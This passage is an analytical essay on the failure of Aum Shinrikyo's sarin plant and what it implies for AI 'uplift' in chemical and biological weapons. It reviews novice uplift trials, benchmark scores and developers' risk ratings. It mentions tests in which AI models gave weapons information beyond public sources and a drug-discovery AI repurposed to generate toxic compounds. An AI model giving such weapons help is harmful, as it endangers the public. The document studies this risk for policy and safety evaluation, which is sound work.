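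Still, many people in Japan knew how to run a chemical plant. Aum lacked such people because it could not recruit openly and valued devotion above experience. Secrecy and bad management are therefore better seen as reasons Aum lacked tacit knowledge than as competing explanations for the failure.

Haste is part of the same explanation. Danzig and colleagues observe that terrorists acquire practical knowledge through trial and error, which takes time. The young crew might have learned to run the plant by working on it carefully for long enough, but Asahara and Murai never gave them that time. An experienced crew might have coped better with the rush or refused to start.

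Police pressure explains why the project ended better than it explains why the plant failed. The breakdowns and the July leak happened before anyone in authority had connected Satyan 7 with sarin. The police and the press ended Aum's chance to keep learning, but when the newspaper story stopped the project in January 1995, it had already gone more than a year without factory production.

The cult gave Tsuchiya little say, which is the strongest evidence against the view that a lack of knowledge alone caused the failure. An experienced plant engineer might have had just as little say unless he also held a high religious rank.

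A lack of people who had run a chemical plant looks like the most direct cause of the failure, with secrecy and Asahara's leadership behind it. This judgement is tentative because all these weaknesses were present from the start, which makes their effects hard to separate. A group that had experienced plant engineers but was just as secretive, hurried and badly led would provide a better test, but nobody has found one.

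## What the case shows about AI help with chemical weapons

An AI model might have told the crew in Satyan 7 some of what an experienced plant engineer would have, though it could not have tended the machinery. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much an AI model adds to what a person could do with other public tools, such as a search engine. In uplift studies, they give the same task to people with and without a model and compare the results.

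The comparison with other tools matters because an alarming answer from a model can add very little to what those tools already provide. Tsuchiya learned to make sarin largely by reading. A model that repeated what he had read might have saved him time, but he would have ended up with the same small sample.

### The sceptical argument

People who doubt that AI changes much can argue from Aum roughly as follows:

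1. Aum had money, trained scientists and several years.
2. It still failed to make sarin at scale, because it lacked skills that people learn by practice and that text does not carry.
3. AI models supply text.
4. So AI leaves the main barrier standing.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defends the middle step of this argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent full instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which needed five years to produce it. The factory's staff made progress only after the designers came to work beside them, and then spent three more years adapting the process to the site.

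Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects AI-written instructions to have the same problems. A beginner cannot tell when the instructions are wrong, and even correct ones need adjusting to local equipment and materials. She adds that a team that has worked together for years knows things no member knows alone, so a model could not get that knowledge by copying a single expert.

The journalist Peter Bergen draws a similar lesson from Aum itself in a September 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. The cult had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, yet it killed only 13 people with nerve agent in a crowded subway. Bergen cites this, the Islamic State's weak mustard gas and a string of failed ricin plots as evidence that the barriers to such weapons were very high. But the subway death toll is a poor measure of those barriers, because Aum had destroyed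 its purer sarin a few months earlier for fear of discovery.

Aum's scientists had never run a chemical plant. The cult's failure shows that money and a recipe were not enough, but it is much weaker evidence of how the same group would have done with competent advice.

Bergen himself does not expect the barriers to last. He thinks terrorists, who are often well educated, will probably be able to create pathogens with the help of AI and synthetic biology. He takes the warnings seriously because they come from the heads of AI companies and not from politicians. This is a rather weak reason, since those companies have an interest in making their products seem powerful. He also cites tests by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, in which 15 of 27 AI models gave information about weapons of mass destruction that went beyond what was publicly available.

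Bergen's chemical example is a 2022 experiment in which a company took an AI system built to find safe drugs and rewarded it for toxicity instead. Within hours it generated thousands of potentially toxic compounds. Bergen adds that nobody knew whether a chemist could make them. New compounds would not have helped Aum anyway, because its difficulty was making a known one in quantity.

### Can text carry the skill?

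In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments greatly overstate the importance of tacit knowledge. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. From this case and published work on viruses, they list the elements of a successful technical project that a model can put into words. They then questioned three AI models from 2024 and got accurate guidance on a demanding virology task. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users to biological weapons.

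A conversation can show that instructions are accurate, but not that a beginner could follow them. The Norwegian's case is better evidence because he actually did the chemistry. But he needed only enough for his own attack, so his work was more like Tsuchiya's in the laboratory than that of Murai's crew in the plant.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, takes a position in between. It reports that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, citing OpenAI's o3 model, which did better than 94% of specialists at finding faults in virology procedures. It also stresses that novices would still have to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures, and that nobody knows how much the models' knowledge adds to the risk in practice.

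The crew at Satyan 7 probably needed skill in fault-finding most. Equipment there leaked and broke down for months, and an experienced engineer can often explain a fault from a good description. A model may be able to do the same, but only if people in the building notice the fault and describe it properly, and Aum's crew had little idea what a plant looked like when it was working properly. Models that can give advice over live video, which Bengio and colleagues also mention, would depend somewhat less on the crew.

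AI increasingly does more than supply text. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the distinctive danger comes from automated systems that combine knowledge, planning, purchasing and physical work. Such a system could in principle do some of the work that Aum lacked the people to do. For now, though, setting up an automated chemical factory in secret would take more engineering skill than Aum had.

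The online essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* takes the opposite view from the sceptics. It blames the cult's failures on a lack of understanding that a powerful enough AI could supply, and claims that technical help would have made its weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal". This is a large exaggeration, at least for sarin. Three orders of magnitude would mean 13,000 deaths in Tokyo instead of 13. The essay's evidence is that the subway sarin was impure, but the cult made it in a hurry from leftover ingredients as the police closed in, and advice would not have given it more time.

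### What carries over from biology

Most of this debate concerns biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes about biological weapons throughout, and so do Brent and McKelvey, except in the Norwegian case. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, is also discussing biology when it warns that language models can help "substitute for previously tacit knowledge". Bengio and colleagues cover both biology and chemistry, but their evidence on tacit knowledge comes from virology.

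Several of the sceptics' points also apply to a chemical plant. A process that works in one place needs adapting to another, a crew has to learn to work together, and beginners cannot easily spot bad advice. The points about living material do not apply. Microbes can die or become contaminated with other microbes at every stage, which accounts for a good part of the difficulty that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

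Chemistry and biology differ most at the laboratory bench, where Danzig thought a trained chemist could more or less follow a recipe. If he was right, written help should be more useful in a chemistry laboratory than in a biology one. This makes the failure of Satyan 7 less reassuring, because all of Aum's sarin victims died from material made in a laboratory. AI could matter a good deal without making factory production any easier, if it let a group without a chemist like Tsuchiya do what he did.

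### A test with novices

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), released in July by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, is one of the largest uplift studies so far and one of the few to cover chemical weapons. The researchers asked novices to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They had 527 usable teams, 137 of them in the chemical part.

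Of the chemical teams, 47 had only the internet and 45 had an unreleased AI model from the start. The other 45 wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model's help in a second session. This let the researchers measure help with creating a plan separately from help with improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in chemistry, although the experts rated 69% of the 90 AI-assisted chemical plans as having received expert-level instruction. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both the new and the revised plans. The model did not improve the science in the chemical plans. It helped somewhat with the practical side when people were revising, but not enough to count as material. Only the radiological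 plans showed a material improvement, and Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before its wider release.

The two chemical results are compatible. The other teams may already have found most of what they needed on the internet, or the novices may have received good instruction but been unable to turn it into a better plan. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would presumably expect the second explanation.

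Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened. On average, the technical experts gave an AI-assisted chemical plan an 11% chance of delivering its weapon and the same chance of causing mass casualties. They seem to have assumed that an attacker who released a chemical would nearly always hurt a great many people. That has rarely been true. In the historical database the researchers used for comparison, 214 of 387 chemical plots led to the use of an agent, but only 11 caused 100 or more casualties.

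We can also learn little from the study about a group like Aum. Its imaginary chemical attacker worked alone with $7,500, while Satyan 7 cost about four thousand times as much. Participants had to have passed at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject but could not have a degree in one, so Tsuchiya would have been overqualified. They did have to describe how they would scale up production, but only in writing and within six hours.

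Gupta and colleagues left out people with more training partly because they think such people can already plan or carry out an attack without a model. Aum's plant is a fairly clear counterexample. In a June 2025 draft of their paper, Brent and McKelvey complained that standard tests overlook how much AI can help people who are already skilled. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring fields. A laboratory chemist who suddenly has to help run a factory is in that position, and would be a much better subject for studying cases like Aum's.

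### From the screen to the bench

Developers often rely on multiple-choice tests, which are far cheaper than studies with people. A typical example is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). The company tested its Beam model on 408 weapons-related chemistry questions, each with four possible answers. Beam got 62.4% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Other models that anyone can download scored between 58.6% and 78.2%.

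Reflection AI itself cautions that a high score does not show an ability to help make a weapon. Multiple-choice questions also do not test the hardest part of fault-finding, which is thinking of the possible causes.

Biology offers some evidence of how far results from computer-based tasks can mislead. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers 57 novices who worked on biology problems at a computer. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, AI made them about four times as accurate.

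Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models with some safeguards switched off. Their only training was in safety and how to use AI. The main measure was whether they could finish three linked tasks that stand in for the work of building a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% finished all three, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

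So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The AI group got further through almost every stage of the work. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from slightly less likely to about 2.6 times as likely. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they learned hand skills better by watching than by reading.

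More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. Determined beginners who can try as often as they like can evidently learn some skills that experts regard as tacit, which counts against the sceptics' view.

A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States points mildly the other way on AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five with AI finished all the stages at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had finished. The groups were so small that one person's result could change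 the comparison, and staff helped anyone who got stuck.

The more useful finding may be an anecdote from early runs, in which an AI model that could see and hear kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. This happened less after Romero-Severson and colleagues switched to a text-based model. But Satyan 7 was full of equipment that the cult had designed or assembled itself and that had no manual, so a model's general knowledge would have been least reliable there.

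Newer models have since overtaken those used in both trials, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Neither trial involved chemistry. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier uplift studies with human participants, and the three done in laboratories were all biological. According to Bengio and colleagues, part of the reason is that a realistic experiment on chemical weapons could break national security laws or the Chemical Weapons Convention, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes, such as making a medicine. A substitute for running a plant would be far more expensive than one for bench work.

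### How developers rate the risk

The big AI companies' ratings do not fill this gap. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help people towards such weapons. OpenAI called this precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the danger level, only that further testing might show it had. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

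These decisions reflect caution more than any measured help with chemistry. Anthropic's danger level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and Google DeepMind's warning combined chemical and biological risk. Bengio and colleagues report that chemical risk has received less attention than biological risk. All three companies have since released more capable models.

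Reflection AI rates chemical risk separately, and in November 2026 it rated Beam's as "Limited". By the company's definition, this means that Beam adds no material danger beyond that of similar models people can already download. If all of those models gave dangerous help, Beam could give the same help and keep its rating. The company tested Beam's biological abilities in several ways, including a trial with 20 people, but for chemistry it describes only the multiple-choice test and mentions an outside assessment without giving details.

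### Secrecy and skill

The trials and ratings do not test whether an AI adviser would have eased Aum's choice between keeping its work secret and getting skilled help, so any answer is inference. A model would have given the cult an informed second opinion that it could not safely seek from outsiders. That could be more useful to a secret group than to an ordinary company, which can hire a consultant.

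How secret the advice would be depends on who runs the model. A company that offers a model through its own service can refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious users, so asking it for help would carry some of the risk of asking a stranger. Developers give up most of that oversight when they publish a model for anyone to download.

Good advice would also have helped only if Asahara accepted it, since he would still have given the orders. Given his taste for science fiction, he might have taken advice from an AI model more readily than from a junior follower like Tsuchiya, but he might equally have ignored advice to slow down.

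AI advice could still have helped Aum learn faster. Nakagawa thought the plant needed a few more years, so even if a model had halved that time, Aum would have needed at least another year. The police raided Kamikuishiki less than three months after work on the plant stopped. An AI adviser would therefore probably not have got Satyan 7 working in time, though a more patient group, or one the police were slower to raid, might have had the extra year.
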